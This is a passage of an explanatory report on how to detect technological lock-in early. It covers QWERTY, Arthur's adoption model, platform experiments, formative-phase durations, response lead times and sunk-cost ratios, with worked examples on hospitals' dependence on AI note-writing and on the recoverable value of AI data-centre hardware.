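# Early Indicators of Technological Lock-In

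## What technological lock-in is and why early warning matters

Technological lock-in occurs when leaving a technology costs so much, or takes so long, that its users stay even when they would prefer an alternative. The textbook case is the typewriter keyboard. Most people who type in English still use the QWERTY layout, which went into production in the 1870s, although computers don't require it and inventors have patented several layouts that they considered better.

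The economic historian Paul David, who made this case famous, traced the layout in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who filed for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. The machine's typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to make jams rarer. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. Sales were poor, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines that avoided jamming by not using typebars were already reaching the market.

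Touch typing emerged in the late 1880s, and its pioneers built it around the Remington keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which led more typists to learn the same layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines gave in and offered QWERTY as an option. David argues that the machines adapted to the typists because manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, while typists could not easily relearn a layout.

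Changing the typewriter's keyboard layout in 1880 would have inconvenienced a few thousand owners, but fifteen years later it would have meant retraining the typing profession. Hardly anyone had a reason to worry about the layout in 1880, when Remington's typewriter business had only just escaped bankruptcy. An early warning has to come while change is still easy and there is little evidence of lock-in.

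### Path dependence, increasing returns and momentum

David's article is also the usual starting point for the idea of path dependence, in which a process's outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. Path dependence is easy to confuse with lock-in, but history can strongly influence a technology that is still easy to abandon. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a sociological critique of AI risk scenarios, distinguishes path dependence, which explains how history steers a development in a particular direction, from lock-in, which refers to the processes that make a choice hard to reverse once people have settled on it.

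In the keyboard story, they are connected by increasing returns to adoption, which means that a technology becomes more attractive to the next user as more people use it. David pictured someone drawing a ball at random from an urn of coloured balls, then putting it back with another of the same colour, so that each red draw makes the next red draw a little likelier. Typists who choose a layout one after another behave in a similar way. If the returns go on increasing without limit, a theorem by the economist W. Brian Arthur and two co-authors implies that the share of one colour will approach 100 percent. Nobody can predict which colour it will be, and the earliest draws have the most influence. Arthur's 1989 article on competing technologies modelled adoption in this way, and in his model an accidental early lead can give one option the whole market.

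The historian Thomas Hughes studied large technical systems. His term "technological momentum" describes their tendency to keep their direction as money, organisations and skills build up around them. The idea also fits a technology with no close competitor, because momentum does not require a contest between products.

### Where lock-in comes from and what an assessor can measure

Seven sources of lock-in recur in this literature, and most of them leave traces that someone can count.

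| Source | How it holds users in place | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and learning | Producers get cheaper and better with volume, so a newcomer starts behind | Switching cost: the gap in price and performance to the alternative |
| Network effects | Users gain from sharing a technology, so leaving alone is worse than leaving together | Switching cost, for one user alone and for all users at once |
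| Sunk investment | Owners cannot get their money back by selling the assets or using them elsewhere | Sunk-cost ratio: the unrecoverable share of the investment |
| Switching costs | Moving takes money, staff time and lost service | Cost and duration of actual migrations |
| Standards | Other firms build products to the same specification | Standards that presuppose the technology, and products that depend on them |
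| Skills | People learn one way of working and lose, or never acquire, the others | People trained in the technology against people who can work without it |
| Rules | Laws, contracts and procedures assume the technology | Legal provisions that require or presuppose it |

Another sign, which doesn't belong to any single row, is the number of critical functions (activities whose interruption would soon cause serious harm) that nobody has a tested way to continue without the technology. Several sources of lock-in combine to produce this condition, and it is the sign closest to lock-in itself.

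The sunk-investment row is based on ordinary accounting. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that a firm will keep an inferior machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a better one. The rows on skills and rules draw more on David's later work. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared the codes and information channels an organisation needs to function with highly durable capital assets. Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency*, reviewed the concept across eight fields and likewise listed existing infrastructure, a sunk cost, alongside the laws, bureaucratic routines and job roles that people build around it. Network effects add the cost of coordinating with others to the cost of the change itself, which is why railway lines seldom change gauge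 unless their neighbours do, according to the encyclopedia entry *Path dependence*.

An assessor who relies on only one of these signs can easily choose the wrong one. Someone watching typewriter factories in 1890 would have seen the cost of changing a keyboard falling and might have concluded that the market was open, even though the cost that mattered, retraining typists who had learned in typing schools, was rising.

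### Was QWERTY a mistake?

David wrote that competition had driven the industry to standardise its keyboards on "the wrong system". His evidence was US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the layout that August Dvorak had patented in 1932. In those experiments, the gain in efficiency repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and reported virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Later work on the keyboard's origins has also tended to make the layout look less accidental. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) reports that it was about as close to an optimal solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have managed in 1873, and Galbraith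 and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, treat it as a deliberate design with a competitive strategy behind it. David has had defenders, though Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, thought one of the more substantial defences missed Liebowitz and Margolis's argument.

Liebowitz and Margolis mostly examined what people claim when they call something path-dependent. They distinguished three degrees, which they illustrated with the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats. If the formats were equally good and chance picked VHS, the choice lasted but nobody lost by it. This is first-degree path dependence. If Beta was better but nobody could have known so at the time, the path dependence is second-degree. People may regret the outcome and find it costly to change, but they made no error given what they knew. In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is worse and also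 remediable, meaning that a feasible way to get the better one exists, or once existed, and people did not take it. Only this third kind is a market failure, and they think it is rare.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that somebody usually stands to profit from preventing lock-in to an inferior technology. In an example they take from Arthur, the first adopter earns 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, although B pays more once enough people have adopted it. Without intervention, adopters choose A. But if someone owns B, for example through a patent, the owner can pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 expected adopters, an owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments and an owner of A no more than 1,450, so B should win.

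Their account of the real videotape contest supports the same conclusion. Sony's Beta had the American market almost to itself for about two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977, and within months VHS was outselling it. Buyers wanted longer recordings and the larger VHS cassette held more tape, so they preferred VHS despite Beta's head start in a market with strong network effects.

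This is a good argument about markets with owners. It is weaker where nobody owns the technology or where the users are public bodies, and Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that less is known outside markets. Their standard for an error is also strict, because they count staying as the right choice if the cost of organising a change exceeds the gain. For example, a thousand offices might each gain 100 from a new system if all of them moved, but only 20 if one moved alone. If moving cost each office 60, none would move alone, and each would miss a net gain of 40. If moving cost 120, staying would be sensible. The offices would be locked in either way, so an assessor who wants to know whether switching is becoming harder needs to notice both situations.

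### The search for QWERTY in the laboratory

It is rarely clear from history which of two technologies was better, so Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, built small artificial markets in which they could decide beforehand which platform was better. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, eighty people took part in groups of four, each with two players of one kind and two of another, rather like buyers and sellers. In every period, each player chose one of two platforms. Players earned more when players of the other kind chose the same platform, and less when the other player of their own kind did.

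*Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), which repeated Hossain and Morgan's experiment, sets out the payoffs. In one version, four players together on platform A earned 9 points each after the access fee, and four on platform B earned 7. A player who moved from B to A while the others stayed would have earned 1. So a group could in principle get stuck on B, each member waiting for the others to move. To make that more likely, Hossain and Morgan usually opened only the worse platform for the first five of fifteen periods, then opened the better one too.

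It made no lasting difference. In sixty such markets, the players always converged on a single platform, and it was never the worse one. A better platform with a higher fee needed four periods to reach 90 percent of the market. A worse newcomer drew some players away for two periods and then lost them. Hossain and Morgan concluded that theorists had imagined the danger and that real markets give little reason to fear it. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), thought the theory should be abandoned, except for people stuck with an inefficient language, because switching languages really is difficult.

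Cowen's exception matters more than he suggested. Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment left out two things that David's and Arthur's accounts depend on. Payoffs depended on who was present in that round, not on how many people had adopted the platform so far, and players did not arrive in random order, since each market always held the same four. The experiment also made one platform better for everybody, whereas in Arthur's model different users prefer different technologies. One can add that the players had no investment like a typist's training to lose and could switch platforms every period by paying an access fee.

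Heggedal and Helland found a different weakness. With 108 students in Norway, they first reproduced the original result. Then they raised a single payoff, the reward for being the only player of one's kind on the worse platform when both players of the other kind were also there, from 13 points to 24 in one version. Everyone choosing the better platform was still an equilibrium, and still the best one for the group. But the better platform's share stayed below 30 percent over the last ten periods, compared with above 80 percent under the original payoffs once players settled down. A head start for the worse platform also lowered the chance that a player would choose the better one, by 11 percentage points with the raised payoffs and by 9 points with the original payoffs, though the second estimate is less certain.

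Even so, they did not find a case like QWERTY. Their groups failed to agree on anything, and in the final set 27 percent of decisions changed from one period to the next. Heggedal and Helland say these failures are not lock-in to an inferior platform. The experiments are decent evidence that network effects alone do not trap people who can switch freely, but they did not involve people who would first have to retrain, write off equipment or get a law changed. Most of the signs in the table would apply to those cases.

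### Lock-in without harm

Lock-in can be beneficial or harmless. A company that chooses a power system for its factory may live with the choice for decades, but Liebowitz and Margolis note that it may have understood and accepted this from the start. A shared standard is useful because people stay with it. A rising sunk-cost ratio or a growing number of trained staff may therefore only mean that a good technology is spreading, and whether the lock-in is harmful has to be argued separately. Goldstein and colleagues add that the answer can depend on the period, the place and whose interests are counted.

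The better case for early warning comes from second-degree path dependence, in which a choice that was reasonable given what people knew at the time later proves regrettable. Liebowitz and Margolis do not regard this as a failure, which is fair when judging past decisions, because people should not be blamed for what they could not know. But an assessor looking forward can expect some of what people learn about a new technology to be unwelcome, and whether they can act on it will depend on the cost of reversal at that point. That cost is therefore worth tracking even while the technology looks like the best available.

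AI is the obvious current example. Jedlička expects early choices about training data, system architecture and whether developers release their models openly or sell access to them to shape what comes later. An organisation can also become dependent on one supplier, which is provider lock-in, or on AI in general, so that it could change supplier but could not do without AI. Jedlička's main criticism is of forecasts in which human influence declines step by step. In his view, they include only the feedback that strengthens the trend and leave out the strikes, bargaining and political resistance that earlier technologies provoked and that AI has begun to provoke. A warning system that counted only the forces holding a technology in place would have the same flaw, and would raise false alarms, in which an indicator crosses its threshold but lock-in does not follow.

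## Deciding what would count as irreversible, and how early a warning must come

People can disagree about whether a technology is locked in because they have different alternatives in mind or expect different people to make the change. An assessment therefore starts by specifying the technology, its use, the alternative, who would have to make the switch, the highest reversal cost they would accept, and how long they could take. Reversal cost is the money, time and lost service needed to replace the technology in that use with that alternative. The point of irreversibility is the date after which this cost exceeds the accepted limit.

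Theory does not give a date at which a technology becomes locked in. In *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008) extended Arthur's model of competing technologies in a simulation and observed that Arthur had not analysed the point of lock-in in detail. They measured it by the probability that a market would return to an open state, with equal numbers of adopters on each side. That probability is easy to calculate in a simulation, where the researchers write the rules. Someone assessing a real technology has to work with cost estimates and needs a limit to compare them with. It is best to set the limit before making the estimates, because anyone who sets it afterwards can always place it just above them.

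### How the answer changes with the level

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to write up notes from recorded consultations. Its managers would accept spending up to 2 percent of one year's budget and taking up to twelve months to reverse that choice. The costs and times below are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the entries.

| What the user leaves | Alternative | Who has to act | Cost (share of yearly budget) | Time | Within the limits? |
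|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Another company's AI software | One hospital | 0.5% | 5 months | Yes |
| AI note-writing | Medical secretaries and doctors' own typing | One hospital | 1.8% | 10 months | Yes |
| AI note-writing | Medical secretaries and doctors' own typing | Every hospital in the country | 4% | 4 years | No |

A single hospital that gives up the AI software can hire secretaries from elsewhere. If every hospital gives it up at once, there are too few secretaries to hire, and the country has to train them first. The hospitals can easily change supplier, so there is no provider lock-in, but as a group they are past the point of irreversibility and locked in to AI itself. An assessor who checked only how easily hospitals change supplier would miss this. Easy switching might even speed up lock-in to AI, because a buyer who can always change supplier has less reason to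 hold back.

Firms and governments already spend money to avoid depending on one supplier. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) mentions airlines that buy from both Airbus and Boeing, and governments that buy Linux to counter the dominance of Windows. Such buyers may accept more expensive or technically inferior goods so that no single supplier can monopolise the market. Buying from both manufacturers makes an airline less dependent on Boeing, but not on jet aircraft. A claim that "AI is becoming irreversible" therefore needs separate assessments at levels such as the supplier and the technology, each with its own alternative and limit.

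### What a lead in the market tells an assessor

The most obvious warning sign is that one technology is pulling ahead. Arthur's model shows how reliable that sign is. In the version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), everyone owns an outdated machine. When it wears out, the owner picks technology A or B and keeps it. Users are of two equally common types, R and S, and arrive in random order.

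Suppose R-type users get a value of 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, while S-type users get 8 from A and 10 from B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everybody. If a user finds the two equally valuable, an R-type chooses A and an S-type chooses B.

At first R-types choose A and S-types choose B, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival. When A is 20 ahead, its extra adopters are worth 2 points, which exactly cancels an S-type's preference for B, and the S-type still chooses B. At a lead of 21, A is worth 0.1 more than B even to an S-type, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. Likewise, once B leads by 21, everyone chooses B.

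The chance that A wins from a given lead is (lead + 21) / 42. (The web page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, which derives the barriers and the probabilities, mistakenly swaps the chances for A and B.) The average number of further adoptions before the market locks in is (21 − lead) × (21 + lead). With a lead of 10, A's chance is 31/42, or 74 percent, and the market locks in after an average of 11 × 31 = 341 more adoptions.

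| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Chance that the market draws level before A locks in | Average further adoptions until lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 441 |
| 5 | 62% | 76% | 416 |
| 10 | 74% | 52% | 341 |
| 15 | 86% | 29% | 216 |
| 20 | 98% | 5% | 41 |

A visible lead is weak evidence of which technology will win. After 100 adoptions, one technology is on average 10 ahead, with 55 percent of the market to the other's 45, but the trailing one still wins about one time in four. Waiting for a clearer lead can delay the warning until after lock-in. If the market locks in to A at the average moment, after 441 adoptions, A leads by 231 to 210 and has only 52 percent of the market. An assessor who waited for A to reach a two-thirds share would raise the alarm 189 adoptions after lock-in.

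In the model, lock-in also comes before irreversibility. At a lead of 21, a payment of 0.1 would bring an S-type back to B, and the payment needed rises by 0.1 with every further adoption. If the assessor's limit is 5 points per user, the market passes it at a lead of 71, fifty adoptions after lock-in. This explains Arthur's finding that small subsidies or taxes no longer affect choices in a locked market. A large subsidy can, but it may drive out the dominant technology instead of restoring competition, so a government that wants to keep both technologies in use has very little room for error.

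Arthur described a case with a similarly short window. Steam, electric and petrol engines competed to power the first cars, and in North America petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam designs. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. Arthur thought steam might have proved better with equal development, but he advised caution about such engineering claims.

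The model is of limited use because it assumes that buyers cannot wait, that nobody owns a technology or sets its price, and that adoption keeps adding value without end. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains level off. Hydroelectric power gets costlier with use as the good dam sites run out. He also wrote that none of his models fit the most common real case, in which people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and users and equipment have adapted to it by the time those conditions change.

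The model has a more basic limitation for assessing AI. Every user in it gives up the old machine for A or B and cannot go back. The model can therefore describe competition between AI suppliers, but lock-in to AI itself is built into it.

### Can uncertainty or outside events keep a market open?

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, used Arthur's model to argue that lock-in is less inevitable than he thought. They simulated markets of 10,000 adopters and reproduced his result: all ten runs moved toward lock-in, though some had not reached it when the simulation ended. Then they assumed that users cannot perceive a lead smaller than 5 percent of the market and follow their own taste when they see no difference. Lock-in disappeared in nine of ten runs. The result was similar when users switched only for a gain of at least 5 percent.

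A lead of 21 adopters locks in a market of any size, but it is a smaller share of a larger market. At 231 to 210, it is 4.8 percent of the market, so users with this blind spot would not notice it and the competition would continue. At 10,000 adopters, they would notice only a lead of more than 500, while a lead that changes by coin toss is typically around 100.

Lock-in depends a lot on what people do when they are unsure. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar assume that they fall back on their own taste, which keeps the market open. They might instead try to guess which technology will win. In his 1983 paper, Arthur thought that such expectations could fulfil themselves even with very little basis, and in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) he concluded that rational expectations about later users' choices can make lock-in worse. An assessor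 could ask buyers whether they know how many others use a product and whether that affected their choice.

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar also simulated ways out of an existing lock-in. Once A had two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 adopters, they modelled a breakthrough in B by raising both types' preference for it tenfold and cutting their preference for A to a tenth or less. The lock-in never broke, and reversing it took changes ten times larger still. But when S-types stopped gaining anything from other people's adoption, the market tended to return to balance. In the worked example, an S-type would then compare 8 with 10 and choose B. This suggests that making products compatible may do more to keep a lock-in reversible than inventing a better alternative. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff give the example of a competition authority that makes Microsoft publish its source code so that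 other companies' products can work with Windows.

Their main argument is that lock-in comes from two selection mechanisms that reinforce each other, typically the market and the technology, and that a third, such as a political decision or a company's change of strategy, can break it. In their example, the end of VHS, the DVD's share grew for reasons other than video, such as its capacity for storing data, until the video market tipped to it. They also infer that lock-in is more likely early in a technology's life than in a large, established market, so a government that wants to keep rival technologies in competition has to act early, for example by buying the one that is losing.

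This is a reasonable objection to calling a lock-in permanent, but it helps less when a change must be made within a time limit. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff derive conditions for a break-out without estimating from data how long one takes, and VHS stayed dominant from the early 1980s until well into the 1990s. A hospital that allows itself twelve months for a change cannot rely on a break-out that may take fifteen years. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel found no lock-in in their simulations without further stabilising returns, so it is more useful for an assessor to check whether each new user still makes the technology more attractive to the next.

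### Dating the window for action

The period when a technology's course is still easy to change is hard to recognise while it lasts. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's 1980 work. Van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, explains that early on there seem to be endless ways to develop a technology, but nobody knows which will succeed. By the time people can estimate the outcome, earlier decisions and investments make change difficult. Researchers have tried to date the start and end of this period.

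Van Merkerk looked for the first signs of narrowing, before a market exists. He calls them emerging irreversibilities, patterns that make some actions easier and others harder. His possible examples include growing attention to a research topic, results that become the standard solution to a problem, more available funding, wide agreement on which applications are promising, and roadmaps that a whole industry follows.

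Van Merkerk illustrates the idea with the carbon nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms, which he had also discussed in an earlier article with Harro van Lente. He counted how often the word "nanotube" appeared in the titles of scientific articles between 1991 and 2002 and found a steep rise. In 1999 the *Journal of Nanoparticle Research* began publication, which gave scientists in the field a place to publish and made it easier to join the trend. Van Merkerk expected the journal to become harder to undo the more successful it was. Roadmaps work in a similar way. The chip industry writes down where it expects its technology to go over, say, ten years. Companies base their own plans on the document, and a company that wants to go elsewhere has to spend more to do it.

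This approach works early, and many of its traces have dates, such as the first specialised journal, roadmap or dedicated funding programme. But van Merkerk gives no threshold at which a pattern becomes hard to escape, and he stresses that any pattern can in principle be reversed. He adds that some irreversibilities exist mainly in people's minds, and that the only way to find out is to try acting against them. Counting article titles also doesn't distinguish a field that will matter from a fashion. These signs are better for deciding when to start measuring costs than for deciding that time is running out.

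Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, dated a later period, the formative phase. This is the early part of a technology's life, when its makers experiment with designs and build up the firms, rules and first customers it needs for wider use. After comparing several markers, they preferred to date the start of the phase from the first sequential commercialisation, which is the first commercial application that begins a series of products, and the end from the year in which 2.5 percent of potential adopters had adopted. Across sixteen technologies, the phase lasted 22 years on average, ranging from 4 years for a method of refining oil to 85 for the stationary steam engine.

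| Technology | First sequential commercialisation | 2.5% of potential adopters | Years between | Dominant design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engine | 1717 | 1802 | 85 | 1764 |
| Motorcycle | 1900 | 1921 | 21 | 1901 |
| Passenger car | 1888 | 1911 | 23 | 1909 |
| Jet aircraft | 1952 | 1959 | 7 | 1958 |
| Nuclear power | 1954 | 1967 | 13 | 1970 |
| Mobile phone | 1979 | 1993 | 14 | 1973 |

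The last column gives the year in which one design became the standard, according to Bento and Wilson. They collected these dates but did not use them as a marker. In eleven of the fifteen technologies with both dates, the dominant design came before the 2.5 percent mark, sometimes by decades. Some of the dates are debatable. The one for mobile phones, for example, refers to an early portable handset. Still, an assessor who wants to influence which design wins should not wait for 2.5 percent adoption.

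Formative phases averaged 17 years for technologies that could easily replace an existing one because the networks and habits they needed were already there, and 31 years for those that could not. The sample is small, the grouping relies on judgement, and the difference passes only a lenient statistical test. Oil refining and jet aircraft had the shortest phases, and both, like nuclear power, developed under the pressure of the Second World War. In an earlier report, *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, Bento and Wilson (2014) wrote that the phase takes at least a decade even on more optimistic estimates, but three of the sixteen durations in the later article are shorter.

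Bento and Wilson warn that their work cannot be used to analyse technologies that are still developing, partly because some of the markers require a technology's whole history. An assessor can follow the 2.5 percent marker as it happens, but only after deciding who counts as a potential adopter. For cars, Bento and Wilson used American households. For AI, the choice between all firms, all workers and all tasks could move the date by years. All sixteen technologies succeeded, so the study gives no durations for technologies that failed. The phase ends when mass adoption begins, which may be well before or well after a given use becomes irreversible.

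### How much lead time a sign needs

A sign's lead time is the time between when it crosses its threshold and when lock-in becomes irreversible. The sign is useful only if its lead time is longer than the total time people need to detect it, decide how to respond, and build the alternative.

If statistics arrive once a year, detection takes one year. If a government then needs two years to consult and pass a law, and five to build the alternative, a warning must come at least eight years before the point of irreversibility. A sign that comes six years before is two years too late, because the alternative will be only three years into construction.

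This assumes that dependence goes on growing until the alternative is ready. If the decision stopped that growth, for instance because the law barred new contracts from the day it passed, the response would take only three years and the sign would come three years earlier than needed. Finding out which case applies matters because a sign that is useless in the first can give ample warning in the second.

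The response can also be faster. If the statistics came quarterly and the government had agreed in advance what it would do when the sign crossed its threshold, so that the decision took six months, the total would drop to five years and nine months, just inside the six-year lead. Building part of the alternative beforehand would save more time, but it would mean paying for something that people may never need.

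The required lead time also depends on the level. The hospital in the first table could change its AI supplier in five months. Adding a year to detect the problem and six months to decide brings the total to 23 months, so a sign with two years' lead is enough. If all hospitals were to give up AI note-writing, training the secretaries would take four years. Adding one year for detection and two for the decision brings the total to seven years, so the six-year sign again comes too late.

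Some markets lock in too quickly for any indicator to give enough warning. In the worked example of Arthur's model, lock-in comes after 441 adoptions on average. At 100 adoptions a year, that takes less than four and a half years, so a government that needs eight years to respond would be too late even if it were warned on the first day. Most of the technologies Bento and Wilson studied developed more slowly. If the assessor takes the 2.5 percent mark as the deadline, an eight-year response must begin by the fourteenth year of an average formative phase. In jet aircraft and oil refining, however, the whole phase lasted less than eight years.

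From a lead of 10, Arthur's market locks in after 341 further adoptions on average, but it can lock in after 11. A few very long contests pull the average up, so well over half of such markets lock in sooner. An assessor who estimates a sign's lead time from past cases should therefore plan around the shorter lead times rather than the average.

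## Measuring sunk investment

The sunk-cost ratio is the share of an investment that its owners could not recover. To calculate it, an assessor estimates the cost of replacing the assets in their present, partly worn condition, subtracts their value in their next-best use, and divides the result by the replacement cost. If a machine would cost $100,000 to replace in its current condition and the best outside buyer would pay $28,000, the ratio is 72 percent. The calculation excludes past wear because the owner would also have borne that loss by keeping the machine.

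Measures of sunk investment depend on which spending the assessor includes. Equipment and buildings appear in company accounts as assets, but staff training and most software that a firm writes for itself do not, because accountants treat them as running expenses. *Intangible Asset Specificity* (Payne-Mann and Sloan, 2026) shows how much this can distort recovery rates by reworking figures from bankruptcy filings in Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*. In the original figures, intangible assets such as patents and software recovered 25 percent of their recorded cost. Adding what firms had probably spent on developing such assets themselves reduced recovery to below 3 percent. For the parent company of American Airlines, the rate for routes, airport slots and other intangibles fell from 421 percent to 89 percent. The estimates of in-house spending are rough, since they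 count all research spending and a flat 30 percent of selling and administrative costs.

Suppose a firm spends 60 on equipment, 30 on its own software and 10 on training. If it could recover 35 percent of the equipment spending, 3 percent of the software spending and none of the training spending, the ratio of unrecoverable to total spending is 65 percent for equipment alone and 78 percent for all three. This calculation includes money already spent on training but not the cost of training people to use an alternative technology, which is a switching cost.

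The assessor also has to choose a valuation date, because resale prices can change quickly. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use for AI, sold new for $25,000 to $40,000 from mid-2024 into early 2026. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that second-hand units sold for up to $50,000 when supply was tightest in mid-2024, so an owner could have sold at a profit and the ratio was below zero. Prices then dropped sharply. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by Harrison, who works for a company that resells such equipment, puts retired units at $15,000 to $20,000.

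### Why owners keep a system that costs more

Liebowitz and Margolis's point about inferior machines amounts to an avoidable-cost rule. The owner compares the full cost of a new system with the avoidable cost of the old one, which is what the owner would save by no longer using it.

Suppose an old system has a total cost of 10 per unit of output, with 4 going to fuel, staff and repairs and 6 to equipment that is already paid for and has no other use. A new system has a total cost of 7. Anyone starting from nothing would choose the new system, but the owner of the old one would save only 4 by shutting it down, so the old system stays until the new one's total cost falls below 4.

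If the owner could sell the equipment, the avoidable cost of keeping it includes the sale price as well as the running cost. The new system then has to cost less than the two combined.

| Sunk-cost ratio of the old equipment | Avoidable cost per unit | Does a new system at 7 replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | No |
| 72% | 5.7 | No |
| 50% | 7.0 | The two are level |
| 0% | 10.0 | Yes |

This lock-in lasts only until the equipment wears out, because the owner would then have to spend the 6 again and would compare 10 with 7. It lasts longer when the parts wear out at different times. Suppose 4 of the 6 is for a building that lasts 24 years and 2 is for machines that last 6 years. When the machines fail, staying costs 4 to run and 2 for new machines, which is still less than 7. The owner will replace the machines three times and switch only when the building wears out.

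Nobody in this example is making a mistake. The owner would commit the sunk-cost fallacy if the new system fell to 3 and they still refused it because of the money already spent. A useful test is whether someone who received the old system as a gift would keep running it. If so, past spending isn't distorting the decision. Political commitment can also hold a technology in place, regardless of resale values. A minister may keep a project going to avoid admitting an error or to protect jobs in a region. An assessor should record this commitment separately because it can end with a change of government, and governments have abandoned heavily funded projects.

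### What owners recover when they sell

Military orders for aircraft and missiles fell steeply at the end of the Cold War, and many American plants closed. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) uses equipment sales records from three large plants in southern California. For one plant, Ramey and Shapiro also had the original prices of 127 pieces of equipment, mostly items that sold for at least $10,000. After adjusting for price changes and wear, they found that the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost.

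More specialised equipment lost more of its value on resale. A new forklift would lose an estimated 41 percent of its price if resold immediately, an ordinary machine tool 62 percent, and a gantry profiler 83 percent. Gantry profilers cut sections of wings and fuselages and can be over 75 feet long. After allowing for age and type, other aerospace firms paid about 40 percent more than outsiders did, but they bought only a quarter of everything sold at the three plants. One outsider bought a wind tunnel and rented it to customers such as designers of bicycle helmets, most of whom had no use for its top speed of 270 miles an hour.

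The 28 cents may be too high for a whole plant. Ramey and Shapiro left out two very large structures that sold at a discount of about 96 percent, and the plants had not sold any buildings. Owners of old plants often demolish them because meeting current environmental standards would cost more than a buyer would pay. On the other hand, the plants were selling when the industry had little need for equipment. At Ramey and Shapiro's request, the economist Todd Pulvino ran a similar calculation on 391 aircraft that airlines had sold while air travel was growing. He found a 3 percent discount, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

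Kermani and Ma covered far more industries, using appraisals instead of sales. An American firm that reorganises in bankruptcy has to estimate what its assets would fetch if it closed and sold them, normally over six to twelve months. Kermani and Ma collected about 400 of these estimates from 2000 to 2018. For aerospace equipment the estimates averaged 32 percent, close to Ramey and Shapiro's 28. Firms in bankruptcy have some reason to estimate low, to make liquidation look unattractive, but the averages also match what lenders assume when they accept equipment as security.

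| Assets | Share recovered | Sunk-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Transport services, fixed assets | 62% | 38% |
| Electricity and gas, fixed assets | 50% | 50% |
| Average industry, fixed assets | 35% | 65% |
| Business services, fixed assets | 31% | 69% |
| Equipment of a closed aerospace plant | 28% | 72% |
| Communications, fixed assets | 24% | 76% |
| Car dealers, fixed assets | 4% | 96% |

These figures use depreciated book value as the replacement cost and cover only what firms own. Some retailers rent their premises, so what they own there is mostly fittings made for one shop and worth little to anyone else.

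Before a technology has a resale market, an assessor can judge it by the properties that Kermani and Ma found to reduce recovery. Assets recover less if they are expensive to move, made to order, or quick to lose value. These properties, together with the share of equipment in an industry's assets, account for nearly 40 percent of the differences in recovery between industries, and customisation has the largest effect.

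Firms behave much as the avoidable-cost rule predicts. Where recovery rates are 10 percentage points higher, firms are 5 to 10 points more likely to sell some fixed assets in a given year. Ramey and Shapiro describe a plant that ran at very low output for almost a decade without selling equipment. They think this may have been sensible, since selling would have raised little and orders might have returned. Low use is therefore weak evidence that an owner is about to leave. Kermani and Ma also found that uncertainty reduces investment more where recovery is low, so low recovery can slow a technology's spread as well as prolong its use.

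### An estimate for an AI data centre

In 2026 Foxconn, which builds AI servers, estimated the cost of a data centre with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at up to $47 billion per gigawatt of capacity. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, that includes up to 3,557 racks of servers at about $9.1 million each. The racks therefore cost $32.4 billion and everything else $14.6 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a similar split for a typical centre, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest.

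*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives cost shares from the brokerage Bernstein that separate the power supply from the building. Generators and turbines take about 6 percent of spending, transformers 5 percent and backup power units 4 percent. On a total of $47 billion, that is about $7 billion, which leaves $7.6 billion for the building, cooling and other items. Applying one firm's percentages to another firm's total is rough, but chips make up so much more of the total that this hardly affects the result.

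The next-best use depends on whether one company or the whole industry gives up AI. A single company can sell its chips to another AI company, but if the whole industry left, those buyers would be gone. The estimate therefore has a recovery column for each case, both for a centre that has just opened.

| Part | Cost | Working life | Other uses | Recovered if one owner leaves | Recovered if all leave |
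|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $32.4bn | 3–7 years | Other AI firms, scientific computing | 50% | 10% |
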